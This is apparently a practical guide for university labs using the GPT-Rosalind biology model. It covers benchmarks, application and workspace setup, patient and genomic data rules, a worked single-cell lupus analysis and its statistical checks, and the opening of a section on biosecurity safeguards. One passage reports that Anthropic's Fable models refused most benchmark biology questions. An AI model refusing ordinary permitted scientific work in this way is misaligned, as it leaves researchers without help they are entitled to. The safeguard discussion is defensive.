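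GPT-Rosalind-5.5 still leads GPT-6 Astra on only one test in the table, LifeSciBench, by 3 points. This fits the earlier finding that its extra training helps most with explaining and judging biology, but the difference is small enough that a new version of the test could have caused it. For bench troubleshooting, OpenAI gives no LabWorkBench score in the September announcement, so the best available evidence is still GPT-Rosalind's June lead over GPT-5.5, an older model than GPT-6 Astra.

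OpenAI does not appear to have published a direct comparison between GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the general model it released in November. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two new OpenAI tests that come close to academic research. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, and the model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new computational methods for problems such as predicting protein stability, and OpenAI scores each method's accuracy and novelty separately. GPT-Rosalind's scores on these tests would be more useful to a university lab than further MedChemBench scores.

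Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, is also missing from these comparisons. OpenAI left the earlier Fable 5 and 5.1 out of the September biology results because they refused most of the questions. Fable is therefore a poor substitute for GPT-Rosalind unless Anthropic has relaxed its limits on biology questions for the lab.

The June scores also do not apply to GPT-Rosalind-6, which a lab on the Academic Plan could use only if OpenAI included it in the limited Research-tier release. The PI should judge the plan by the 5.5 model and use the October 30 addendum if OpenAI offers the newer one. The 5.5 scores may slightly overstate the model's performance for a lab on the Discovery tier, where extra safeguards could block some answers.

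### Tests from outside OpenAI

Outside evidence on whether biological specialisation helps is mixed. Genentech's *AssayBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the results of phenotypic screens, experiments that alter many genes one at a time and record how the cells change. Genentech found that the leading general models beat both language models built specifically for biology and agents designed for biomedical work. For a lab choosing between a specialised product and a good general one, this is a point in favour of the general one.

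The AssayBench result does not apply directly to GPT-Rosalind, which is not in the benchmark's headline findings. A biology model can lose to a strong general model simply because it was built on a weak base, but OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind on what was then its flagship model. Genentech also found that further training on the task improved performance. Its findings suggest that specialisation helps when the starting model is strong, but that a stronger general model can later erase that advantage. OpenAI's chemistry scores show the same pattern.

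AssayBench also shows that all these models have much room to improve. Using the results of a repeat experiment as the prediction scored nearly twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro. Performance also fell on recent screens and varied with how often other scientists had cited a study, which suggests that the models had partly memorised published results. A lab that tests a model on a well-known dataset may therefore be measuring its recall of those results.

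*scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers labs with single-cell data a benchmark of long analyses with verifiable answers. It is closer to their work than most of LifeSciBench. For genomics more broadly, Li and Ho have released ten GeneBench-Pro problems with full explanations and given 50 unpublished ones to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Those 50 would allow a fair comparison between GPT-Rosalind and newer general models if OpenAI gave the testers access to GPT-Rosalind.

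A lab on the Academic Plan may be able to compare the models itself. In September, OpenAI said it would make GPT-6 Astra available to Business users, so a sponsored workspace should include a strong general model alongside GPT-Rosalind. The PI can give both models the same files and question, use the same high effort setting, and run each several times. Finished but unpublished analyses are the best test material, because the lab knows the answers and the models cannot have read them. If GPT-Rosalind does no better on five or six of these, the lab should use the general model for that kind of work and keep GPT-Rosalind for questions the general model refuses.

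## Applying, setting up the lab's workspace and choosing what data to put in it

Before a lab can compare GPT-Rosalind with a general model on its own data, it has to get the model working. Setup can seem finished too early, since a PI can have an approval email, a new workspace and an installed plugin but still not have access to GPT-Rosalind. The lab also has to decide which data it may use. The Academic Plan runs on a ChatGPT Business workspace, which does not automatically include the protections in OpenAI's Enterprise contracts.

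OpenAI publishes detailed set-up steps for institutions and gives academic labs separate instructions. Both probably follow much the same order, but a lab should use the academic version wherever they differ.

### Before applying

The PI should first check whether the university already has GPT-Rosalind. At Washington University in St. Louis, for example, the computing department, WashU IT, has announced access for the university's researchers through a dedicated workspace, with instructions for signing in and selecting the model. A PI there could ask to join that workspace instead of setting up a new one. OpenAI also asks applicants to check whether a lab manager or co-investigator has already started an application before they submit another.

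The PI may not have the authority to accept OpenAI's terms. Many US universities let only certain officials sign contracts, and the rule often covers terms that a person accepts by ticking a box. The PI can send the terms to the contracts office to find out who can accept them, and ask the information security office which data it would allow in the workspace. It is better to do this before the free year starts, so that a month's wait for answers doesn't use up a month of free access.

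### Filling in the application

OpenAI verifies both the applicant and the institution. While GPT-Rosalind was in preview, institutions applied through the form in OpenAI's *Request access*, which led to a government ID check and a request for basic business information. The Academic Plan has its own verification requirements, but a PI should still have an ID ready and use the same university email address throughout. OpenAI says that recipients of its researcher grants, for instance, must sign in with the exact address on their approved application before they open the set-up link. A browser still signed in to a personal ChatGPT account could cause trouble at this point. Verification is only one part of the review, so passing it does not mean the application has been approved.

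The PI will probably need to describe the lab's research and how the lab will use the model. OpenAI uses this kind of information in its trusted-access programme for general models to distinguish credible, well-governed users from people without a legitimate scientific need, so a specific description will probably do better than a broad one. An immunology lab could write that it studies how T cells respond to chronic infection in mice, that eight people will use GPT-Rosalind to analyse single-cell data and troubleshoot cell-sorting protocols, and that it grows one mouse virus at biosafety level 2.

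Lab members would probably ask the model about the virus within weeks, and OpenAI monitors for misuse, so leaving the virus out of the application would be risky even if it might make the application look simpler. Applicants using the institutional form also had to certify that their answers were accurate and complete after "due inquiry and reasonable diligence". A PI should ask all the lab's members how they plan to use the model before signing anything similar.

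OpenAI also used that form to list what it wanted from an organisation: research with a clear public benefit, a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, one person accountable for safety, and access only for people with a defined need. A small lab without a compliance department can meet most of these requirements with a single page that names the PI as the accountable person, lists the members and why each needs the model, explains how to report a concern to the university, and commits the lab to removing people's access when they leave.

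After submitting, the PI follows the status instructions in the academic application. The receipt confirms only that the form was received, and applying again is unlikely to speed up the decision.

### From approval to activation

Approval is OpenAI's decision to give the lab access to the model, while activation makes the model available in a particular workspace. Before activation, a verified owner or administrator at an institution must accept the terms, acknowledge the prices and authorise activation for the correct organisation. For an academic lab, the PI or lab lead handles this stage. OpenAI warns that accepting the terms does not by itself complete activation.

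If the set-up includes a checkout page, the PI should make sure it shows the sponsored price before confirming. OpenAI gives the same advice to recipients of its researcher grants. While waiting, the PI should not buy ordinary Business seats in the hope that OpenAI will convert them later.

The simplest way to test activation is for the PI to switch to the approved workspace, start a new chat and look for GPT-Rosalind in the model picker. If the model appears, activation has worked for at least one account. It makes sense to invite the other members only after this test, because any later fault is then more likely to come from one person's permissions than from the lab's approval.

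### Giving members the model

To add members to an institutional workspace, the administrator opens the workspace settings, selects Members, enters email addresses or uploads a list, and chooses a role and seat type for each person. Academic labs have their own instructions for adding members. Joining either kind of workspace does not by itself give a person access to the model, so someone has to check each new member's model permission.

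OpenAI's help page also explains how to create custom roles, but this procedure is only for Enterprise and Edu workspaces, and the lab's workspace does not have the controls for it. At a university that uses custom roles, switching the model off in one role does not override another role that switches it on. To remove someone's access, administrators have to check all of that person's roles and groups.

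Each member then signs in to Codex with the approved workspace, installs the Life Sciences Research plugin, starts a new thread and selects GPT-Rosalind. In ChatGPT, members turn on the skills they need (ready-made procedures for particular tasks), then start a new chat with the model.

Installing the plugin is probably the step that people most often mistake for the end of setup, because the plugin also works with general models. A student could get sensible answers from protein databases for a week without using GPT-Rosalind. This would ruin any comparison between the models, so lab members should record the model's name with every analysis.

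| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has approved the lab, but nobody can see the model | Wrong workspace, or activation is incomplete | Switch workspace, then check the application for an unfinished step |
| The PI can see the model, but a student cannot | The student has joined without model permission | The PI checks the student's seat and permission |
| The plugin works, but GPT-Rosalind is not listed | The plugin is running with a general model | Check the approved workspace and the member's permission |
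| GPT-6 Rosalind Research is missing from the Chat tab | OpenAI does not offer it there | Open Work or Codex; if it is still missing, check for Research approval |
| The verification link has expired or keeps repeating | The verification process has stalled | Contact OpenAI Support and do not apply again |
| The settings have no custom roles | The PI is following the Enterprise and Edu steps | Use the Academic Plan's access instructions |

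OpenAI Support needs the exact error message, the time and time zone, the workspace ID, the application's status and a list of what the lab has already tried. A screenshot often shows more than the error, so the PI should check it for research data before sending it. Identity documents belong only in the verification process, never in a support message.

The PI still has administrative work after set-up. Someone has to remove rotation students when they leave the lab, and checking the member list each term would catch anyone the lab forgot to remove. Members cannot make the model available through a public website, and a co-author at another university is not automatically an authorised user.

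### Training, storage and privacy

OpenAI does not train its models on Business customers' data by default, which helps protect unpublished work. This default does not cover how long OpenAI stores a conversation or who can read it.

For Business accounts, OpenAI has usually kept conversations until the user deletes them, then erased them within 30 days unless the law requires otherwise. In 2025, for example, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as part of The New York Times's copyright lawsuit. The order covered ChatGPT Team, as the Business plan was then called, but not Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September, but any chats a lab on the Team plan deleted while the order was in force would have been kept. The PI should check whether the Academic Plan's terms set a different retention period.

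OpenAI states that approval for GPT-Rosalind does not turn on Zero Data Retention or Enhanced Privacy. Under Zero Data Retention, OpenAI does not store the prompt or the answer after processing a request. OpenAI's help page for GPT-Rosalind does not define Enhanced Privacy. Judging only by the name, it may mean tighter limits on storage or staff access. A PI whose data agreement depends on Enhanced Privacy should get the definition in writing.

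Institutional customers can have more protection. OpenAI supports special workspaces for regulated data in Enterprise deployments and offers the contracts that US health-privacy law requires. According to Sonoma State University's *How does OpenAI ensure data privacy and security for educational institutions?*, the Edu plan also lets a university set its own retention period. The PI should ask whether the academic workspace has that control, since automatic deletion is more reliable than relying on eight people to delete their own chats.

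OpenAI's advice to leave large files in place can give a false sense of privacy. Codex can work on a 40-gigabyte file without uploading all of it, but whatever the model reads still goes to OpenAI. This could include column names, the first 20 rows, error messages and results. The plugin can also send information to other organisations. If it searches a public database for an unpublished protein sequence, the database's operator receives the sequence too.

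### Which data the lab can use

| Data | Decision | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | Use it | The licence, and whether every file is open to everyone |
| The lab's unpublished results | Use them if the PI accepts the storage terms | Patent plans and any funder restrictions |
| Collaborators' or company data under contract | Keep them out without written permission | Who may receive the data under the contract |
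| Identifiable patient data | Keep them out | Whether the lab can properly de-identify them |
| Controlled-access human genomes | Keep them out | The agreement with the National Institutes of Health |

Whether to include unpublished results is the most debatable decision. Analysing new data is one of the main reasons to have the model, so banning unpublished data would remove most of the plan's value. Some labs will not want an outside company to hold a discovery before publication, though most already keep drafts and spreadsheets with cloud companies. By default, OpenAI does not train on the lab's data, which removes the worst worry, that a result might turn up in another user's answer. The PI should still ask the university's technology transfer office before putting in a compound or sequence that the lab hopes to patent.

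A lab can't put data it received under a contract into the workspace just because it considers the risk low. If a drug company shares compound structures under an agreement that names the university as the only recipient, sending even one of them to OpenAI could break the agreement. The company might agree to an exception, which needs only a short written amendment signed by both sides' authorised officials. Papers and grant applications that lab members are reviewing also belong to other people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, bars its peer reviewers from putting applications into generative AI tools.

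### Patient data

HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, covers most healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle identifiable health information for them. Before receiving this information, a contractor must sign a business associate agreement (BAA), which limits how it can use the information and requires it to report breaches. If a hospital lab puts patient records in a ChatGPT workspace, OpenAI becomes one of these contractors. OpenAI can sign BAAs for Enterprise deployments, but joining the Academic Plan does not create one. A lab should assume it has no BAA unless the university's privacy office can produce a signed copy.

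WashU IT describes its ChatGPT Edu workspace as appropriate for protected health information and explains that OpenAI does not train on the conversations. OpenAI does not train on data in a Business workspace by default either, but that alone does not make the workspace appropriate for protected health information, because HIPAA still requires the BAA.

Some university labs fall outside HIPAA because their university applies it only to its clinics and medical school. These labs must still follow the patients' consent forms, the conditions set by the university's ethics board, and any agreement with the hospital that supplied the data when deciding whether they can share patient records.

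A lab can often solve the problem by de-identifying the data, and HIPAA allows two methods. Under the "safe harbor" method, the lab removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, most locations smaller than a state, and dates about the patient that are more precise than a year. The lab must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains. Under the other method, a qualified expert documents that the risk of identification is very small.

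A table with each patient's tumour type, year of diagnosis and gene activity could therefore pass the safe harbor test, but adding exact biopsy dates would make it fail, even without names. Researchers often receive a "limited data set", which keeps dates and ZIP codes for studying when or where disease occurs. HIPAA still protects this data, even though it looks anonymous, so it should stay out of the workspace. Even properly de-identified records may come with a contract that forbids sharing them.

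### Controlled-access human genomes

NIH shares many human genomes through dbGaP, a database where anyone can read about a study but scientists must apply for individual participants' records. These records, called controlled-access data, contain no names or other HIPAA identifiers, so a lab could correctly decide that they pass the HIPAA test and still have no right to put them in ChatGPT. NIH restricts them because a genome is very hard to make anonymous. Anyone who has DNA from the same person or a relative may be able to match it to the record.

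To get the data, the PI and the university agree to use them only for an approved project and not to share them with anyone outside the approved request. Since January 25, 2025, new and renewed agreements have also required the university to attest that its systems, and any outside cloud service that handles the data, meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal security standard for sensitive information. Pasting a few lines of one person's genetic variants into ChatGPT would send them to a company that the lab's request almost certainly does not cover.

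In March 2025, NIH issued a notice on generative AI for labs that train models on controlled-access data. Because a model can reproduce parts of its training data, NIH told these labs not to share such a model outside the approved project or keep it after the project ends. A lab that only asks GPT-Rosalind questions is not training a model, and by default OpenAI does not train models on those questions. But entering controlled-access data would still disclose it to OpenAI, which the older rules forbid without approval.

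A university could in principle include an OpenAI deployment in its request to NIH and show that the deployment meets the security standard. This would be realistic for an institution with an Enterprise contract and its own security staff, but much less so for a PI with free Business seats. NIH revises its terms, so the university official who signs the requests should confirm the current rules before the lab relies on any exception.

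### A lab with mouse and human data

Suppose an immunology lab has unpublished single-cell data from 12 mice and controlled-access single-cell data from 100 patients and 100 healthy people. The lab has found an unusual group of T cells in the mice and wants to know whether the patients have it too.

The lab can use the mouse data in Codex if no contract prevents it. The human data should stay on the university's secure computing cluster. A shared drive is the most likely source of accidental exposure, because an agent looking for data tables may search every folder it can open. The account that runs Codex should have no permission to read the human folder, since telling the model to ignore it is not enough.

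GPT-Rosalind analyses the mouse data and finds 40 genes that mark the unusual cells. It matches them to the equivalent human genes and writes a script that looks for the same pattern in human cells. The lab tests the script on a human dataset that anyone can download. A lab member then copies the script to the cluster and runs it there without Codex.

If the script fails, the lab member should try to reproduce the fault with the open dataset and give GPT-Rosalind the error message from that run, not the original. Error messages sometimes include the line of data that caused the problem, which could contain a participant's ID and genetic information.

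When the script works, it produces a score for each of the 200 people and a summary. The summary might show that the unusual cells make up an average of 6% of T cells in patients and 2% in healthy people. The individual scores stay on the cluster. The lab could publish the two averages in a paper, so it can probably ask GPT-Rosalind about them. But some studies also restrict summary results, so the PI should check the agreement first.

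If someone opens the human files in Codex by mistake, the PI should disconnect Codex and call the university's security office and its NIH signing official the same day. NIH's standard agreement requires the lab to report the incident within 24 hours of discovering it. The lab should not delete the conversation before those calls, because it may be the best record of which data left the cluster.

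## Running an analysis and checking the result

GPT-Rosalind analyses a dataset by running software on it, so a scientist has to check both the calculation and the conclusion the model draws from it. A mistake in either can produce a tidy report with the wrong answer. Auslander (2026) warns in *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs* (PLOS Computational Biology) that AI output in this field can directly become an analytical decision, and that wrong results can look reasonable while obscuring where the information came from.

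Auslander also notes that these tools let clinicians and bench scientists with little computing experience use advanced methods. Bioinformaticians and computational biologists are most likely to catch the model's mistakes. A lab with neither should find a colleague who can review its first few analyses.

### How the model works on a file

Suppose a scientist wants to know how immune cells differ between healthy people and patients with lupus, an autoimmune disease. The data are in a folder that Codex can open. GPT-Rosalind first looks at small parts of the data, such as the file names and column headings. It then chooses an analysis and either writes a script or calls an existing tool to process the full files. The model reads the output, perhaps a table of 30 rows or an error message, and decides what to do next. OpenAI says this approach is usually faster and more effective than putting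 the whole dataset into the conversation.

The model can miss any problem that its scripts do not check for. If the sample sheet labels the two groups 1 and 2, and the model wrongly treats 1 as "patient", every later step may run without errors and still give a reversed result. The person who made the sample sheet could quickly spot this mistake.

According to OpenAI's product page, a scientist using the Workbench's sequencing workflows checks the inputs and approves an analysis plan before the run, then inspects the quality measures and saved outputs. Mistakes are easiest to fix in the plan, before any results depend on it. The plan should list the samples in each group, the filters and the statistical test. If it is as vague as "identify significant differences", the scientist should ask for more detail before approving it.

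OpenAI cautions that work with a lab's internal data is not fully available out of the box and may need custom setup, depending on how the lab has organised the data. A standard file format is a sensible place to start. Once an analysis works, GPT-Rosalind can turn it into a skill that the lab can reuse. The lab should check the analysis before saving it, because the skill will repeat any mistake in the original.

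### The viewers and plugins

The Workbench's viewers let scientists look at the evidence themselves. One shows a DNA or protein sequence letter by letter, and another shows a molecule's structure in 3D. The alignment viewer lines up matching positions in related sequences so that differences are easy to see. GPT-Rosalind can answer questions about whatever is open in a viewer.

For bulk RNA sequencing, the Life Sciences NGS Analysis plugin takes the raw files, a sample sheet and reference files. It returns gene-activity estimates from a program called Salmon, a list of caveats and a MultiQC report, which gathers quality measures from several tools on one page.

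For single-cell data, the plugin starts later, from a table of counts that other software has made. It chooses quality thresholds from the data, removes poor-quality cells, labels the rest and draws a map of them. It also warns the user if it lacks software for finding doublets, which are pairs of cells that the instrument has read as one. The warning matters because undetected doublets affect every later step.

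The Life Sciences Research plugin uses a router to send questions to separate skills for areas such as human genetics and clinical evidence, according to Lab Manager's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Rosalind to Accelerate Research and Drug Discovery*. The plugin can give independent parts of a question to subagents, which are extra copies of the agent that work in parallel. OpenAI has put the plugin on the code-sharing site GitHub, so a bioinformatician can read its procedures before the lab relies on them.

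These searches can go wrong when the same thing has several names. In OpenAI's *life sciences*, a set of examples for developers, the task of ranking drug targets begins by matching these names. For example, several lymphoma drugs target the protein CD20, but gene databases list it as MS4A1. If the software fails to match the two names, it may report that nobody has studied the target.

In OpenAI's tumour DNA demonstration, which led to the mutation KRAS G12C, the NGS plugin also followed samples over time and picked out low-frequency mutations. These are hard to judge because tumour DNA can be a tiny fraction of the DNA in a patient's blood, where sequencing errors can look like real mutations. But OpenAI started with processed records, so other software had already done much of the work of separating mutations from errors. The demonstration is therefore more useful for understanding how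 to explore a list of mutations than how to produce one.

### Cleaning the single-cell data

Suppose the lupus data come from an open dataset of blood cells from three patients and three healthy donors. The numbers in this example are invented. The analysis starts from a count matrix, a table with a row for each of 20,000 genes and a column for each of 33,300 cells. Each entry is the number of RNA molecules from one gene that the instrument detected in one cell.

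The scientist should first check how the samples were collected. If the original lab processed all the patients' blood in March and all the healthy donors' blood in June, no software can reliably separate the effect of lupus from the effect of the date. Programs that correct for processing date could also remove the disease difference. The scientist should approve the comparison only if both groups were spread across the processing dates. The scientist can also check XIST, a gene that is active in most female cells and nearly silent in male ones. If a sample labeled male has high XIST, someone may have swapped two tubes.

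**Quality thresholds.** Damaged cells often have few detectable genes and a high share of RNA from mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing structures. The lab could use fixed limits, such as removing cells with fewer than 500 genes or more than 10% mitochondrial RNA. These are easy to report and compare across studies. The lab could instead set limits from the data, as the plugin does, by removing cells that are unusual for their sample. This adapts better to different tissues, but it can fail to remove damaged cells when most of the sample is damaged.

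Suppose the filter removes 1,900 cells. If 1,500 of them came from one patient, that patient's sample is probably poor, and the lab may need to leave it out. A strict filter can also delete a whole cell type. Neutrophils, a common white blood cell, contain little RNA, so a 500-gene minimum could remove most of them. The plugin's report includes charts of gene counts and mitochondrial RNA, and the scientist should ask for separate charts for each patient before approving the filter's limits.

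Many single-cell instruments capture cells in tiny droplets, and sometimes two cells end up in the same droplet, forming a doublet. A doublet of a T cell and a monocyte, another type of immune cell, can look like a new kind of cell with features of both. Detection programs make artificial doublets by combining data from real cells, then look for cells in the dataset that resemble them.

A strict cut-off removes more doublets than a lenient one, but it may also remove more real cells that are changing from one type to another. The best way to choose between them is to compare the number of cells the program flags with the number of doublets expected. On some common instruments, about 4% of droplets contain doublets when a sample yields 5,000 cells, so the lab should expect around 1,300 among its remaining 31,400 cells. Flagging 1,400 would be reasonable, but if the program flags 6,000 or none,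 the scientist should find out why before approving the step.

The program should run on each sample separately, because cells from samples processed apart cannot share a droplet. It will still miss many doublets made of two similar cells, since two T cells together look much like one large T cell. After this step, the lab has 30,000 cells.

### Grouping and naming the cells

The software adjusts for differences in the total RNA detected in each cell, then groups cells with similar gene activity into clusters. The scientist has to choose how finely to divide the cells. A coarse setting might give 9 clusters and a fine one 22. The coarse setting is safer for comparing broad types such as T cells and monocytes. The fine setting can find rare subtypes, but it can also split one type into several clusters because of random variation.

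A cluster is suspect if nearly all its cells come from one donor, or if it disappears when the software is rerun with a different random seed. The usual map of cells, called a UMAP, is a poor way to check this. It tends to keep similar cells close together, but the distances between separate groups of cells are hard to interpret. Before approving the clusters, the scientist should ask for a table showing how many cells each donor contributes to each cluster.

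Tiny p-values are also weak evidence that a cluster is real. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no true difference. The software made the clusters by looking for differences in gene activity, so testing the same genes between clusters will often give tiny p-values, even if the software has split a uniform group in two. These tests are still useful for finding genes that help name a cluster.

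**Naming cell types.** The scientist can name clusters from marker genes, such as CD3D for T cells, MS4A1 for B cells, and CD14 and LYZ for monocytes. This is easy to check, but it depends on knowing the right markers. A program can instead compare each cell with a labelled reference dataset. That is quicker and more consistent, but some programs will assign even an unfamiliar cell to the nearest known type.

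GPT-Rosalind can suggest a name for each cluster based on its most active genes. Its extra biology training is more likely to help here than with filtering or clustering, which ordinary software does. It can still make convincing mistakes. For example, natural killer cells and some T cells both have high activity in the genes NKG7 and GNLY, so a name based only on those genes could be wrong. CD3D usually helps tell them apart. The scientist should check the markers for every cluster before approving its name, and leave a cluster as "unknown" if they conflict.

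### Comparing patients with healthy donors

The lab now wants to know which genes differ between patients and healthy donors. Two common mistakes can produce a long list of false findings, and a language model's explanation may make the list more convincing.

The first mistake is to test thousands of genes without correcting for the number of tests. If no gene differs, about 5% of tests will give a p-value below 0.05. With 20,000 genes, that is about 1,000 false positives, and repeating the comparison in ten cell types would give about 10,000. Many genes have some published link to immunity, so GPT-Rosalind could probably write a plausible account of how the 1,000 genes contribute to lupus, even if all of them were false positives.

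The strictest common correction, Bonferroni, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so a gene would need a p-value below 0.0000025. This makes even one false positive unlikely but misses many real differences. Most exploratory studies instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings on the list. At a rate of 5%, a list of 200 genes would contain about 10 false ones on average. Controlling this rate is usually a better choice for a lab that plans to retest its findings. If the report gives p-values with no mention of a correction, the scientist should not approve the list. If the correction covers only one of the ten cell types the lab tested, the scientist should ask why.

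The second mistake, treating each cell as an independent sample, is harder to spot. The dataset has 30,000 cells but only six donors, and cells from the same person are not independent because they share that person's genes, age, medicines and blood draw. Measuring another thousand cells from the same patient gives a better estimate for that patient, but very little new information about other people with lupus.

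Suppose each donor contributes 5,000 cells, and one gene's activity varies between cells from the same donor with a standard deviation of 1. The gene's average activity is 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 in the healthy donors, and 1.3, 1.5 and 1.7 in the patients. The difference between the groups is 0.3, but donors within each group differ by up to 0.4. With these numbers, the two ways of testing the gene give very different results.

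| | Counting cells as samples | Counting donors as samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 15,000 against 15,000 | 3 against 3 |
| Difference between groups | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Standard error (uncertainty in the difference) | About 0.012 | About 0.163 |
| Difference divided by standard error | About 26 | About 1.8 |
| p-value | Practically zero | About 0.14 |

Counting cells as samples makes an unremarkable difference look like overwhelming evidence. The p-value is so small that it stays significant even after correction for 20,000 tests, so a report can use the right correction and still be wrong about nearly every gene.

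A simple solution, called pseudobulk analysis, is to add up each donor's counts within each cell type, adjust for how much RNA each donor contributed, and compare the six totals for each gene. The lab could also use a mixed model, which keeps the cells separate but accounts for which donor each came from. A mixed model can use more detail, but it is slower and easier to set up incorrectly. Pseudobulk is the better choice for this lab because anyone can check that the test has six samples. The scientist should confirm this before approving the comparison.

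Three donors per group are enough to find only large, consistent differences. More donors would help far more than more cells.

Suppose the corrected analysis finds 60 genes with higher activity in the patients' monocytes, and many of them respond to interferon, a protein that helps fight viruses. Other studies have found the same pattern in lupus, which suggests the analysis is working but makes the result less new. The lab can say that these genes were more active in monocytes from the three patients, but not that interferon caused their disease. It should also check whether the patients were taking medicines that could explain some of the difference. The result is a hypothesis to test in new donors, which fits OpenAI's description of GPT-Rosalind as most valuable for early discovery and generating hypotheses.

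### Examples from OpenAI's users

OpenAI's October announcement describes how some academic labs are using GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI chose these examples, so they can give a PI ideas for what to try but cannot show how often the model fails. If one of the labs has similar data, the PI could ask its members how long they spent correcting the model's work and whether anyone repeated the analysis without it.

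OpenAI also selected the other early users. Lab Manager reports that the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation, and the drug companies Amgen and Moderna are using the model in their research. In June, OpenAI announced that it would help the drugmaker Novo Nordisk analyse complex datasets and test hypotheses faster. A Novo Nordisk vice president called the partnership an "opportunity to explore" the model's use in drug discovery and stressed the need for trusted data and validated tools. The vice president endorsed trying GPT-Rosalind but gave no results that another lab could use to judge it.

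### Why long analyses go wrong

An analysis with many steps can fail even if the model is good at each one. Suppose a model makes the right choice 90% of the time and the analysis needs seven choices. If the choices are independent, the chance of getting them all right is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. At 95% per choice, it rises to only about 70%.

The cholesterol problem in Li and Ho's GeneBench shows how such a failure can go unnoticed. If an agent never considers why some people missed their blood test, its code still runs without errors, and the output doesn't show that a step is missing. Even GPT-6 Astra fails most GeneBench-Pro problems, so a lab that switches to a stronger general model still has to check the model's work.

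This does not mean that most of a lab's analyses will be wrong, because the tests include deliberate traps and no scientist corrects the model during them. In the lupus example, the scientist reviews each decision before the next step depends on it. This should help a lot, provided the scientist looks at the evidence and doesn't approve every plan automatically.

### A checking procedure

A rough chart for a lab meeting may need only a quick look at the code and inputs. A result that will go into a paper, or determine how the lab spends $20,000 on experiments, needs all of the checks below. Ideally, someone who did not run the original analysis should do them.

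Someone should rerun the saved scripts on the original data in a new folder, without GPT-Rosalind. The rerun should give the same number of cells and the same main result, apart from small differences caused by random steps. If it doesn't, the scripts may depend on a file or a manual edit that nobody recorded.

This check is possible only if the model wrote code for the analysis. Buntz notes that drug companies often have a model write code they can test, rather than letting it convert the data itself. Yunyun Wang, OpenAI's life sciences product lead, told Buntz that models whose answers vary are still good at producing workflows that give the same result every time. A lab should therefore be wary of any number GPT-Rosalind gives in conversation without a script that produces it.

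The original files should be read-only so that the agent cannot change them by accident. Auslander cites a 2026 paper by Zhong and colleagues that proposes giving the file system more control over what AI agents do to files. A simple way for a lab to apply this idea is to let Codex read the raw data folder but write only to another folder.

A wrong calculation can give the same result every time, so besides rerunning the code, the scientist should give the model the original question in a new conversation. If the new analysis uses different filters or a different test and the conclusion changes, the result depends on decisions that the lab needs to justify.

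The lab could test the analysis on data with a known answer. For example, it could take an open dataset from six healthy people and split them into two groups of three, balanced for age and sex. The groups should have few consistent differences. If the analysis reports hundreds of genes as different at a false discovery rate of 5%, it is probably treating each cell, rather than each person, as a sample.

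The lab can then double the counts for 100 active genes in the monocytes of one group and run the analysis again. If the analysis finds 70 of those genes and 4 others, it has missed 30 of the added differences, but only about 5% of its list is false, as intended. The artificial differences also make it harder for the model to succeed by repeating a published result from its training data, which Genentech's findings suggest can happen with well-known data.

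Someone should open every cited paper that supports an important claim and find the relevant figure or passage. A real paper can still be poor evidence if the study was in mice, used a different cell type or found the opposite effect. The scientist should also search for papers that disagree, since a question such as "why does this gene matter in lupus?" makes the model more likely to return evidence that it does. If the model finds nothing on a gene, it is worth searching again under the gene's other names.

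It helps to repeat the analysis with a method that differs in something that could affect the answer. Two pseudobulk programs may agree because they make similar assumptions, so changing the quality limits, the number of clusters or the method of naming cells would be more useful. If 50 of the 60 genes remain after these changes, the main result looks solid, but the other 10 need more caution.

A lab can also ask one of OpenAI's general models to repeat the work or review GPT-Rosalind's code. The second model may catch a coding mistake, but it could share the first model's weaknesses and miss the same problem. Agreement between two OpenAI models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with a colleague who works from the raw data. For the lupus result, the strongest check would be to measure a few of the genes in new donors with a different laboratory technique.

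**Record the model and prompts.** "GPT-Rosalind" is too vague for a methods section because the name covers several models, and two students could use different ones in the same month. The lab should record:

- the exact model name, access tier, reasoning setting and date
- the versions of the plugins and other software
- all the prompts and answers, including failed attempts
- the final scripts, with any random starting numbers
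- every decision that a scientist changed or approved, and why

The failed attempts matter because a lab that tries eight analyses and reports the most striking one is much more likely to publish a false result. A reader who sees only the last prompt cannot know about the other seven analyses.

The Workbench attaches a record to each result showing where it came from, but Torres points out that the whole system runs on one vendor's closed platform. A lab on the Academic Plan should save its own copy of these records outside ChatGPT, since its sponsored access may end before a journal's reviewers ask how it did the analysis.

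The lab also has to decide what to disclose when it publishes. *Ten simple rules for optimal and careful use of generative AI* (Helmy, Selvarajoo and colleagues, PLOS Computational Biology, 2025) gives guidance for scientists in general and cites a study of publishers' and journals' instructions to authors on generative AI. The PI should read the target journal's instructions before the analysis begins, because saving prompts along the way is much easier than reconstructing them a year later.

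## Judging the safeguards against biological misuse

A vaccine lab that wants to know why its virus grows poorly needs much the same advice as someone who wants to grow that virus to hurt people, so the question alone often does not reveal who is asking. This is the difficulty with dual-use research, legitimate research whose methods or results could also be used to do harm.

A developer can make its model refuse questions that could aid biological misuse, which stops some attackers but also some scientists, or it can vet users before giving them access. OpenAI relies mainly on refusals and blocking for its general models and mainly on vetting for GPT-Rosalind. The safety of the Academic Plan therefore depends heavily on how well OpenAI and the principal investigator know the people in the lab.

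### The four safeguards in the June release

OpenAI described four safeguards when it released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the first of which is vetting. OpenAI reviews each applicant's purpose and controls. It also runs business verification and compliance checks on applicants outside government, to catch those that are fraudulent or that it cannot trace. Vetting should work well against an outsider with a fake company, but it is much weaker against a university scientist with bad intentions, because all of that person's documents would be genuine.

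The second safeguard is the model's refusal to help with biological weapons. This works best when the purpose of a request is obvious, so the model may still answer a harmful request that looks like ordinary research.

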